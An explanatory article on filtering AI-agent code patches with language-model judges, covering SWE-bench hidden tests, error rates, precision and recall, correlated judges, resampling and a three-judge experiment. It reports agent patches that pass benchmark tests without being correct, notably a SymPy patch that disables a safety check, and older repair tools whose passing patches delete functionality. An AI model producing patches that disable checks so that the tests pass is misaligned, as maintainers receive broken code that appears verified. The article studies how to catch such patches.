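# Filtering AI-written code patches with language-model judges: accuracy without a reference answer, and what filtering costs in lost correct patches

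## Patches, judges and the ways to check a patch

A patch is a set of edits to a codebase, proposed to fix a bug or resolve an issue (a written description of a bug or request filed with the project). Until recently, people wrote nearly all patches, but AI coding agents now write them too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, searching the code, editing files and running tests until it has a change to submit or runs out of steps. Agents produce patches cheaply and in large numbers, and a good share of them are wrong. Somebody still has to decide which ones enter the codebase, and developers have limited time to read them.

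A filter is a rule that keeps some patches and discards the rest before anyone reviews or merges them. A filter can use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a patch and returns a verdict on whether it is correct. The judge may keep a wrong patch, which wastes a reviewer's time or puts a new bug into the code. It may also discard a correct patch, which nobody will then see.

### One bug, from issue to review

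SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a class for points in the plane that does not allow imaginary coordinates. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, trace the fault to `im()`, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, `im()` always returned a value that Python counts as true, so the class treated every coordinate as imaginary.

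An AI tool called CodeStory proposed running the check only when evaluation is on. This stops the crash, but it also lets users create a point with an imaginary coordinate when evaluation is off. SymPy's developers instead changed the check to raise the error only when the imaginary part is known to be non-zero, which stops the crash and still rejects imaginary coordinates.

Suppose an agent made ten attempts at this issue, some similar to CodeStory's patch and some similar to the developers'. A useful filter would keep the patches that repair the check and drop the ones that disable it.

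*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that Google runs on its internal code. The pipeline starts from a bug report. If a person wrote the report, a model first estimates from the text alone whether the agent has a fair chance of fixing the bug, and the system skips bugs with poor prospects. The agent then makes several independent attempts, at most five per bug in live use and 20 in the experiments on human-reported bugs, with a limit of 25 steps each. The system builds the code, runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files, and discards patches that fail. It also discards any attempt in which the agent's last test run failed. An LLM judge then examines the remaining patches. In live use, a majority vote among the surviving patches picked one per bug to send to a human reviewer, and the patch entered the codebase only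 if an owner of the code accepted it.

Google screens the agent's patches so that developers don't spend most of their review time on failures. On 174 human-reported bugs, only about 11% of the agent's attempts passed the test that the researchers had held back for grading.

### Tests, people and models

Running tests requires an environment where the program builds and runs with the right versions of its dependencies, and a test that triggers the bug. A project's existing tests can show that a patch broke something else, but if they all passed while the bug was present, they cannot show that the bug is gone. Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that developers typically have no test for a bug when it is reported. Some bugs found by automated tools are an exception. Google's sanitizers, which detect memory errors and similar faults in running programs, supply a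 reproduction test with the report. In contrast, Google's reports of null pointer exceptions include only a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed.

Having a person check a patch takes expert time. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, still treats evaluation by experienced developers as the ideal. It also cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge required. Even for the few changed lines in SymPy, Wang and colleagues had to look up the definitions of `im()` and `is_zero` elsewhere in the repository before they could tell what CodeStory's patch did. They add that this effort can't be reused, because a similar but not identical patch needs a fresh review.

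Checking a patch with a language model takes only a model call and a prompt. No one has to write a test or set up an environment, and the model doesn't get tired as a human reviewer would. But a model that only reads the patch has to infer what the code will do without seeing it run, and the text it is given may leave out information it needs.

These checks combine naturally, and Google's pipeline puts the mechanical ones first, then the model, then the person.

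### Judging with and without a reference

He and colleagues give a general definition of an LLM judge. Writing *J* for the judge, it amounts to

*J*(*T*, *C*, *X*, *R*) → (*Y*, *E*, *F*).

The inputs are the type of evaluation *T* (one candidate at a time, a pair, or a list to rank), the criterion *C*, the item under judgment *X* and an optional reference *R*. The outputs are the result *Y*, an optional explanation *E* and optional feedback *F* on how to improve the item. For a patch filter, *T* is usually one candidate at a time, *C* is correctness and *X* is the patch.

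Judges fall into two kinds, depending on the input *R*. A reference-aware judge receives a correct solution along with the candidate, usually the reference patch (the fix that the project's developers accepted) or the tests that grade the task. A reference-free judge receives neither. Comparing a patch with a known good fix is a different task from working out what a good fix must do without help, so accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

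Only reference-free judging is possible for a new bug, because no reference patch exists until somebody fixes the bug, and by then the team no longer needs the agent's patch. Cambronero and colleagues make the same point about their own setting and partly work around it with two model calls. The first uses the bug report and the original contents of the files that the agent edited to draft a "fix specification", which is a diagnosis with a list of properties that a correct change should have. The second judges the patch against that specification. The judge is still reference-free because neither call uses a known fix, and a mistaken specification can lead to a wrong judgment.

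Reference-aware judges are useful for reviewing bugs that developers have already fixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses judges both with and without a reference. The judges under test receive no reference. A separate model, which re-examines a sample of disputed cases, receives the maintainers' patch, their changes to the tests and the names of the tests that must pass. It does not receive the test result or the other judges' verdicts.

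### What a judge receives and returns

Li's simple reference-free prompt gives the judge the repository name, the issue text and the patch. It defines a successful patch as one that fixes the described problem as the maintainers would expect, passes the tests that check the issue, and leaves existing functionality working. The judge returns a rationale of two to five sentences, a verdict of "resolved" or "not resolved", and a probability between 0 and 1 that the patch resolves the issue. If software cannot parse the verdict, Li asks once more, and counts the patch as rejected if the second verdict cannot be parsed either.

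For the SymPy bug, this input would be the complaint about imaginary coordinates and a diff (the standard listing of removed and added lines) that moves an existing check under a new condition. Neither includes the definition of `im()`, where the bug originates. The judge cannot look the function up, though it might have learned the definition in training, or might guess from the diff alone that skipping a safety check is a poor repair.

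Google's judge receives more information: the bug report, the diff, the fix specification, and the results of any tests the agent ran, with logs of the failures. Cambronero and colleagues also tried a variant without the specification, in which the judge reads the agent's trajectory. This is the full record of what the agent looked at and tried while producing the patch, including its own argument for the patch.

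The output there is a yes-or-no judgment, an explanation and a confidence score. The score is zero when the judgment is negative. When it is positive, the score is

exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the response and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the *i*-th of them. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The researchers do not treat it as the probability that the patch is correct, and it need not be one to be useful. A score puts the patches in order, so a team can keep only the top quarter or the top tenth, whereas a bare verdict offers a single level of strictness.

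### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

To measure how often judges err, researchers need many patches whose correctness they already know, at least approximately. Most take them from SWE-bench or one of its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

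A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it, so passing it is evidence that a patch has fixed the bug. Each task also has pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that a patch hasn't broken something else. The agent receives the issue and the codebase but not the grading tests, so these are called hidden tests. A patch resolves the task if it applies cleanly and passes all of these tests.

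SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for issue texts that were too vague and tests that would fail valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task. One task they judged sound concerns a SymPy function, `kernS`, that crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls the function with that input and compares the result with the expected expression.

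The benchmark is now less trusted as a measure of the best models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on it because of flawed tests and because models had been exposed to the tasks during training. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding faults there too. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other successors that cover more programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

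Verified remains convenient for research on judges because the public submissions to its leaderboard supply thousands of patches from many different agents, each with a recorded test result. Li drew on 35 such submissions. But the exposure problem also applies to judges. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the developers' fix or verbatim details of the issue text for some tasks. A judge that has memorised the fix effectively has a reference answer, so its accuracy on these tasks may be higher than on a new bug.

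### Why passing the tests is not the same as being correct

CodeStory's SymPy patch passed the benchmark's tests, none of which tried to create an imaginary point with evaluation off. Wang and colleagues exposed the patch's mistake with a generated test that does this. The developers' version correctly raises an error, but CodeStory's version does not. They also found that the grading runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break behaviour covered by the project's other test files and still count as a success.

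Researchers in automated program repair met this problem long before language models wrote patches. The older tools generated many small edits, often at random, and kept whatever passed a set of tests. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two repair tools on 998 buggy student programs, each with two independently built test suites (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). The tools used one suite to construct a patch, and the researchers graded the result with the other. Patches that passed every test in the first suite often broke behaviour that only the second suite covered. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

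Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it does what it should on all inputs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) concluded in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that the overwhelming majority of the patches reported for three well-known tools were not correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the counts for a set of 105 defects and functionality changes. The tool GenProg produced correct patches for 2 and plausible but incorrect ones for 16, while the tool AE produced correct patches for 3 and plausible but incorrect ones for 24. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. CodeStory's patch is somewhat similar, since it removes an error by disabling the code that raises it.

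Correct patches can also fail tests. OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a code checker for Python, whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

This affects how to read a judge's error rates. Most studies label a patch correct if it passes the hidden tests. CodeStory's patch is correct by that label, so a judge that rejects it for the right reason is counted as making a false rejection. Li therefore treats test results as a reference standard, not as the truth. The accuracy of these labels has to be measured, and it differs between benchmarks.

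### The four outcomes of a filter

Whatever standard of correctness a study uses, each patch put through a filter falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and assume 100 patches, 40 of which are correct.

| | Filter keeps the patch | Filter discards the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is correct** | correct acceptance: 30 | false rejection: 10 |
| **Patch is wrong** | false acceptance: 12 | correct rejection: 48 |

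The base rate is the share of patches that are correct before filtering, here 40%. Precision is the share of kept patches that are correct, 30 of 42 or 71%. Recall is the share of correct patches that the filter keeps, 30 of 40 or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct patches that the filter rejects, 10 of 40 or 25%, and equals one minus recall. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that the filter keeps, 12 of 60 or 20%.

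A reviewer who works through the kept patches notices precision. Recall is harder to notice because nobody reviews the ten lost patches. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates, so a judge with unchanged error rates will have a different precision on patches from an agent with a different base rate.

Papers differ in which class they call positive, so the standard terms change meaning. Li counts correct patches as positive, so a false positive is a wrong patch that the judge accepted. Cambronero and colleagues mostly do the same, but they also use "recall of failing patches" for the share of wrong patches that a filter catches. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) reports that DiffTGen, a tool that generates tests to expose bad patches, identified 49.4% of overfitting patches. This is also a recall for wrong patches,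 and a filter that discarded only the patches DiffTGen flagged would have a false acceptance rate of 50.6%. The higher "false-positive rate" that OpenAI mentions in its screening of SWE-bench refers to sound tasks that it removed, which for patches would be false rejections. Martinez and Franch use "precision" for the percentage of issues that an agent resolves, which involves no filter and corresponds to the base rate.

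## How error rates and base rates set precision and recall

Suppose an agent has produced *N* patches with a base rate of *p*. A judge with recall *T* and false acceptance rate *F* keeps *NpT* correct patches and *N*(1 − *p*)*F* wrong ones. Dividing the correct ones by the total gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If 200 of 1,000 patches are correct, a judge with *T* = 0.778 and *F* = 0.40 (the median rates Li measured for the model GPT-6 Sol) keeps about 156 of the correct patches and 320 of the 800 wrong ones. This raises precision from 20% to about 33%. A reviewer now reads about 476 patches instead of 1,000, but about two-thirds of them are still wrong, and the judge has rejected about 44 correct ones.

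The same judge gives very different results at other base rates. Li's agents resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of their tasks, so the table uses base rates of 20%, 50% and 78%.

| Base rate | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Precision | Share of discarded patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 156 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 389 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 66% | 27% |
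| 78% | 607 of 780 | 88 of 220 | 87% | 57% |

At a base rate of 78%, precision looks good, but most of the patches that the judge throws away are correct.

The table holds *T* and *F* fixed, which is optimistic for the stronger agents. In Li's data, this judge's false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents and tended to be higher for agents that resolved more tasks. With *F* = 0.69 and the same recall, precision at a base rate of 78% would be only 80%, two percentage points higher than with no filter.

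### The likelihood ratio

The formula is simpler in odds. The odds that a patch is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 20% base rate means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing *pT* by (1 − *p*)*F* gives

odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *T*/*F*.

The factor *T*/*F* is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. In the example it is 0.778/0.40, or about 1.94, so an acceptance roughly doubles the odds, from 0.25 to 0.486. The new odds correspond to a probability of 33%, as before. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is (1 − *T*)/(1 − *F*), which is 0.37 here.

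Since *T* cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance cannot exceed 1/*F*. If the example judge accepted every correct patch but still accepted 40% of the wrong ones, precision at a 20% base rate would rise from 33% to only 38%. Halving *F* to 0.20 at the judge's original recall would raise precision to 49%. Reaching 90% would require a likelihood ratio of 36, which at the original recall means accepting only about 2% of wrong patches.

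Real likelihood ratios can be much smaller than that. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had a model assign failure scores to patches and turned each score into a "warning" or a "clear". On their test set, 65.0% of the passing patches and 45.5% of the failing patches received a clear, so a clear had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Half of the patches in that set were correct, and a clear raised the probability that a patch was correct from 50% to about 59%.

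### Score thresholds

A judge that returns a score has a different *T* and *F* for each threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both, and precision improves if *F* falls proportionally faster than *T*. The second row of the table below shows the example judge. The last two rows are invented to show how stricter thresholds might filter the same 1,000 patches.

| Threshold | Recall | False acceptance rate | Likelihood ratio | Kept: correct / wrong | Precision |
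|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 1 | 200 / 800 | 20% |
| lenient | 77.8% | 40% | 1.9 | 156 / 320 | 33% |
| strict | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80 / 80 | 50% |
| very strict | 10% | 1% | 10 | 20 / 8 | 71% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Cambronero and colleagues add a horizontal line at the base rate, which is the precision of a policy that accepts everything. A curve close to this line means that the scores do little to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The curve depends on the set of patches as well as the judge, because precision depends on the base rate *p*. Using the same judge on patches from an agent with a higher base rate raises the whole curve, even if the judge is no better at telling patches apart. A change in the base rate alone does not move a ROC curve, which plots *T* against *F*.

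The threshold can be a fixed score or a percentile. Cambronero and colleagues note that a percentile requires a batch of patches to compare, but it protects against drift in the scores and suits a team that can review only a limited number of patches. In their experiment, the false acceptance rate was 0.28 with the verdict alone, 0.13 with a threshold at the 75th percentile and 0.04 with one at the 90th.

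A fixed score threshold can also pass a larger share of wrong answers when the agent changes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) to score a large and a small Llama model's answers to maths problems. For 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

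Choosing the highest-scoring answer improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another when Iyengar tested a score that combined many weak checkers. On maths problems, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge call. Good average precision over all scores does not guarantee good precision among the top few, so the latter has to be measured separately.

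### Two judges in series

A team might try to raise precision by keeping only patches that two judges both accept. If the judges err independently, their acceptance rates multiply. Two copies of the example judge would keep 0.778² = 61% of correct patches and 0.40² = 16% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio would rise to 3.8, and precision at the 20% base rate would rise to 49%.

But a wrong patch that looks convincing to one judge will often look convincing to another. If ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts on wrong patches, the probability that both judges accept a wrong patch is

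*F*² + ρ*F*(1 − *F*),

and the same expression with *T* applies to correct patches. With ρ = 0 this gives the independent case, and with ρ = 1 the second judge changes nothing.

| Judges (1,000 patches, 200 correct) | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| one judge | 156 | 320 | 33% |
| two, independent errors | 121 | 128 | 49% |
| two, ρ = 0.5 | 138 | 224 | 38% |
| two, ρ = 1 | 156 | 320 | 33% |

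With a correlation of 0.5, the second judge adds 5 percentage points of precision instead of 16, and still discards 17 more correct patches.

Studies of judge panels on other tasks suggest that judges' errors are substantially correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel's equivalent number of independent votes levels off at roughly 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset, with negligible benefit from judges beyond the fifth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Using a different model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

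Majority votes have the same weakness. Iyengar shows that voting lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. This condition is *F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁, where *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ are the rates at which a majority of *k* calls accepts wrong and correct answers. In Iyengar's tests, each call went to a judge drawn at random from eight. On maths problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The factors are 1.05 and 1.03, so voting slightly lowered precision. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, voting improved precision by cutting false acceptances by a quarter and raising correct acceptances by 7%.

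### When an acceptance is worth the risk

Precision alone does not settle whether to use a filter, because the two kinds of error may have different costs. Let C_FA be the cost of keeping a wrong patch and C_FR the cost of discarding a correct one. If a patch has failure probability *q* after the judge's verdict, keeping it costs *q* × C_FA on average and discarding it costs (1 − *q*) × C_FR. Keeping is cheaper when

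*q* < C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR).

Kudum and colleagues apply this standard rule from decision theory to code review. If keeping a wrong patch is as bad as discarding a correct one, the limit is 1/2. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

Accepting a patch is justified only if the odds that it is correct exceed C_FA/C_FR. With a 50% base rate, the odds start at 1, so at a cost ratio of 10:1 the judge's verdict needs a likelihood ratio above 10. With a 20% base rate, the odds start at 0.25, and the likelihood ratio must be above 40. The example judge's likelihood ratio of 1.94 is far too low in both cases. Kudum and colleagues ran into this limit in practice, when none of their calibrated scores justified accepting a patch at 10:1.

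Any filter should be compared with keeping every patch and discarding every patch, two policies that need no judge. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 patches, with C_FR set to 1.

| C_FA : C_FR | Base rate | Filter | Keep everything | Discard everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 20% | 364 | 800 | **200** |
| 1:1 | 50% | **311** | 500 | 500 |
| 1:1 | 78% | 261 | **220** | 780 |
| 10:1 | 20% | 3,244 | 8,000 | **200** |
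| 10:1 | 50% | 2,111 | 5,000 | **500** |
| 10:1 | 78% | 1,053 | 2,200 | **780** |

The filter has the lowest expected loss in only one of the six rows. It beats discarding every patch only if the patches it accepts are worth keeping, and it beats keeping every patch only if the patches it rejects are worth discarding. For this judge, both conditions hold at base rates between about 34% and 73% when the two kinds of error are weighted equally. At a 10:1 weighting, the range moves up to 84–96%.

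The harm a wrong patch does depends on how the filter's output is used. If the output goes straight into the codebase, weighting a kept wrong patch 10:1 against a lost correct one may be reasonable. If a person reviews every kept patch, a wrong one mostly wastes reading time, while a lost correct patch may mean hours of work on a bug that the agent had already fixed. Suppose losing a correct patch is four times as bad as keeping a wrong one. At a 20% base rate, the filter's total loss is then about 498 C_FA, compared with 800 C_FA for each of the alternatives. So a judge that is useless as a final gate can still be worth running before human review.

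The rule requires *q* to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of the patches given a 10% failure probability should fail. Google's confidence score, for example, is not calibrated in this way. Even a well-calibrated probability needs adjusting when the base rate changes. Suppose a judge calibrated on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches gives a patch a 20% chance of failing. The odds that the patch is correct are then 4 to 1. If the patch comes from an agent whose patches are correct only 20% of the time, those odds must be multiplied by 0.25, which raises the chance of failure to 50%.

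### Recall per patch and recall per bug

The calculations so far count each patch separately, but a team usually wants one correct patch per bug. If the agent produced several correct patches for a bug, the team is left without one only if the filter discards them all. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of discarding all *m* correct patches is (1 − *T*)^*m*. For the example judge, this is 22% with one correct patch, 5% with two and 1% with three.

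Suppose the 1,000 patches are ten attempts at each of 100 bugs. Ten bugs have ten correct patches each, ten have eight, twenty have one, and sixty have none, for a total of 200 correct patches. The filter keeps 78% of correct patches. Of the 40 bugs with a correct patch, about 36 (89%) still have at least one after filtering. Almost all of the four or so that don't are among the twenty bugs that the agent solved only once, which are probably the harder ones.

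Repeated attempts also make a false acceptance more likely. For a bug with ten wrong patches and no correct one, the probability that the judge rejects all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Reviewers would therefore still receive at least one wrong patch for nearly all of the sixty unsolved bugs.

These figures assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts on patches for the same bug probably aren't. If the judge misunderstands the issue, it may reject every correct patch for it. If it always gave all correct patches for a bug the same verdict, recall per bug would fall back to 78%. Scores may also depend more on the bug than on the patch. Iyengar reports that a verifier of SWE-bench patches scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from any issues, but 75% of the time when both addressed the same issue.

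With only one attempt per bug, recall per bug equals recall per patch, because no other correct patch can replace one that the filter rejects. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts on SWE-bench Verified with this verifier, at a threshold of 0.5, cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, a loss of about 23% of the correct patches. Under Iyengar's method, the best plan was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

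### Two success rates for *k* patches

Papers on code generation often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* patches, drawn at random from an agent's attempts at a bug, is correct. If *c* of the *n* attempts are correct, this is

1 − choose(*n* − *c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*),

where choose(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* are wrong. Averaging over bugs gives the benchmark score, and for *k* = 1 it is the average share of correct attempts.

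Cambronero and colleagues define two versions of this for filters. Filtered success@*k* uses the *n*′ patches that survive the filter, *c*′ of which are correct:

1 − choose(*n*′ − *c*′, *k*) / choose(*n*′, *k*).

One metric averages only over bugs that still have at least one patch after filtering, so it describes what a reviewer sees. The other metric, (pass & validation)@*k*, describes how many bugs the whole system fixes. It requires at least one of the *k* patches to be both correct and accepted by the filter. Its formula is the one for pass@*k* with *c* replaced by *c*′, and *n* and the set of bugs unchanged.

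An invented example with three bugs and ten attempts at each shows how they come apart.

| Bug | Correct attempts | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without a filter, pass@1 is the average of 60%, 20% and 0%, or 27%. Filtered success@1 is the average of 80% for bug A and 0% for bug C, or 40%. It excludes bug B because the filter removed all of that bug's patches, including two correct ones. (pass & validation)@1 includes bug B, so it is the average of 40%, 0% and 0%, or 13%.

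Filtered success@1 rose from 27% to 40%, while (pass & validation)@1 fell to 13%. (Pass & validation)@*k* can never exceed pass@*k*, because a filter cannot create correct patches. Filtered success can rise simply because a difficult bug drops out of the average. At Google, the strictest cut-off doubled filtered success for a single patch and lowered (pass & validation)@1 by 7 percentage points.

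Filtered success@1 also differs from precision. In the example, four of the seven kept patches are correct, so precision is 57%. Filtered success@1 is lower here because it weights each remaining bug equally, however many kept patches it has.

### Sampling until the judge accepts

An agent that can easily try again might keep producing patches until the judge accepts one. Rejecting a correct patch then matters less, because the agent may produce another. But a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong patch.

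On each attempt, the judge accepts a correct patch with probability *a* = *pT* and accepts some patch, right or wrong, with probability *s* = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The agent reaches attempt *i* only if the judge rejected all the earlier ones, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*i*−1). Adding up the chances of a correct acceptance over at most *N* attempts gives

*S*_N = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

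Iyengar derives this formula and generalises it to several models. As *N* grows, the last factor approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*, which is the precision formula. More attempts make the judge more likely to accept at least one patch, but they do not make an accepted patch more likely to be correct.

With the example's numbers and a 20% chance of success on every attempt, *S*_N is 16% for one attempt, 24% for two, 31% for five and 33% at the limit. One filtered attempt is therefore worse than the unfiltered 20%. After ten attempts, the agent has an 89% chance of having produced at least one correct patch, but the system delivers a correct one only a third of the time. If the judge never accepted wrong patches, the limit would be 100% whatever its recall. Because it does accept some, the search may end on a wrong patch after the judge has rejected a correct one. A count of acceptances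 is a poor measure of progress because it includes these wrong patches. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide attempts among tasks, reports truly correct acceptances separately from tasks that left the pool with a wrong answer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between this limit and the solver's accuracy without a judge the "verifier gain". For the example judge, it is 13 percentage points at a 20% base rate, 16 at 50% and 9 at 78%. They tested it on 144 solver-judge pairs, in tasks such as maths, logic and factual questions. Its predictions of the actual improvement from resampling were more accurate with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a limit. The gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family.

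The formula for *S*_N assumes the same chance of success on every bug, but some bugs are much harder than others, and this makes resampling worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with two types of task. The values come from a small Llama model's results on short Python exercises. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt. The rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The checker, a set of unit tests, accepts every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones.

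When the checker accepts the first attempt, the solution is correct about 84% of the time. If it accepts a later attempt after rejecting the earlier ones, that figure falls to 58% for the second attempt and 42% for the third. The checker is as accurate as before, but the base rate of correct solutions is lower because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. After one rejection, the probability that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%.

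The cost rule then limits how many attempts the agent should make, even if attempts are free. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, because a third would do more harm than good. If a wrong solution does twice as much harm, the agent should stop after one. If it does ten times as much, the agent should not try at all, and Stroebl and colleagues find the same for almost every model they fitted.

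The experiments agree with the model. They used the original tests of two Python benchmarks as the checker and much larger test suites to decide which solutions were correct. With a cost ratio of 4:1, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared. For many of the weaker models, accuracy among solutions that passed the tests was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single unchecked attempt, so no number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o.

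On one of these benchmarks, Iyengar found that the tests missed a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes. They accepted 31% of the wrong solutions from GPT-4o and 1.5% of those from the weak model Vicuna-7B. This is compatible with the earlier results because GPT-4o produces far fewer wrong solutions, so its higher base rate makes up for its higher *F*.

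## Experiments with judges that see only the issue and the patch

The error rates in the worked examples above come from an experiment that Li ran in September 2026, in which three judges each scored the same 8,743 patches without seeing a reference. The patches came from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) that lets the model act only through shell commands. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists 48 mini-SWE-agent submissions, which use different models and settings. Li kept the 35 with complete, consistent test records and public patches, counted here as one agent each, and collected their patches for the same 250 issues. The weakest agent resolved 20.0% of the issues and the strongest 77.6%, according to the hidden tests.

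The judges received the short prompt described earlier, which contains only the repository name, the issue and the patch. It describes the judge as an expert software engineer and the patch as the work of an automated agent, which it does not name. It includes at most the first 30,000 characters of the issue and the first 60,000 of the patch. The judges could not open other files or run code. The main analysis uses one verdict per judge and patch.

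Li planned to use four judges: GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. An outage stopped Claude after it had judged 7,653 of the planned 8,750 patches, so Li left it out of the main analysis and reported its partial results only in a side analysis. Li made this decision before reading any verdicts on these patches, so Claude's performance cannot have influenced it. Seven of Gemini's requests, on three issues, also failed permanently, which reduced the total to 8,743 patches.

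### Error rates of the three judges

The table gives the median error rates across the 35 agents, with the range of false acceptance rates in brackets. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the medians.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% | 1.4 | 0.28 |
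| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% | 1.9 | 0.37 |

All three judges make more mistakes on wrong patches than on correct ones. Gemini and GPT-5 mini accept about two-thirds of the wrong patches from a typical agent, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a patch is correct. If half of the incoming patches are correct, keeping only the accepted ones raises precision from 50% to 58% with Gemini, 57% with GPT-5 mini and 66% with GPT-6 Sol. At this base rate, the rule from the previous section justifies keeping an accepted patch only if keeping a wrong patch does less than 1.4 times as much harm as losing a correct one for Gemini, 1.3 times for GPT-5 mini and 1.9 times for GPT-6 Sol. None of the three is suitable as the last check before a merge.

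Their rejections are more informative. Out of 1,000 patches, half of them correct, Gemini would discard about 172 wrong patches and 48 correct ones. GPT-6 Sol would discard about 300 wrong patches and 111 correct ones. Switching from Gemini to GPT-6 Sol removes about two more wrong patches for each additional correct patch lost. If a team's reviewers read every patch the judge keeps, Gemini is the better filter when losing a correct patch is worse than reading two wrong ones.

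Model-based checkers in other fields also often lean towards accepting answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of checkers used in reinforcement learning, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of maths problems. One exception it cites is a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

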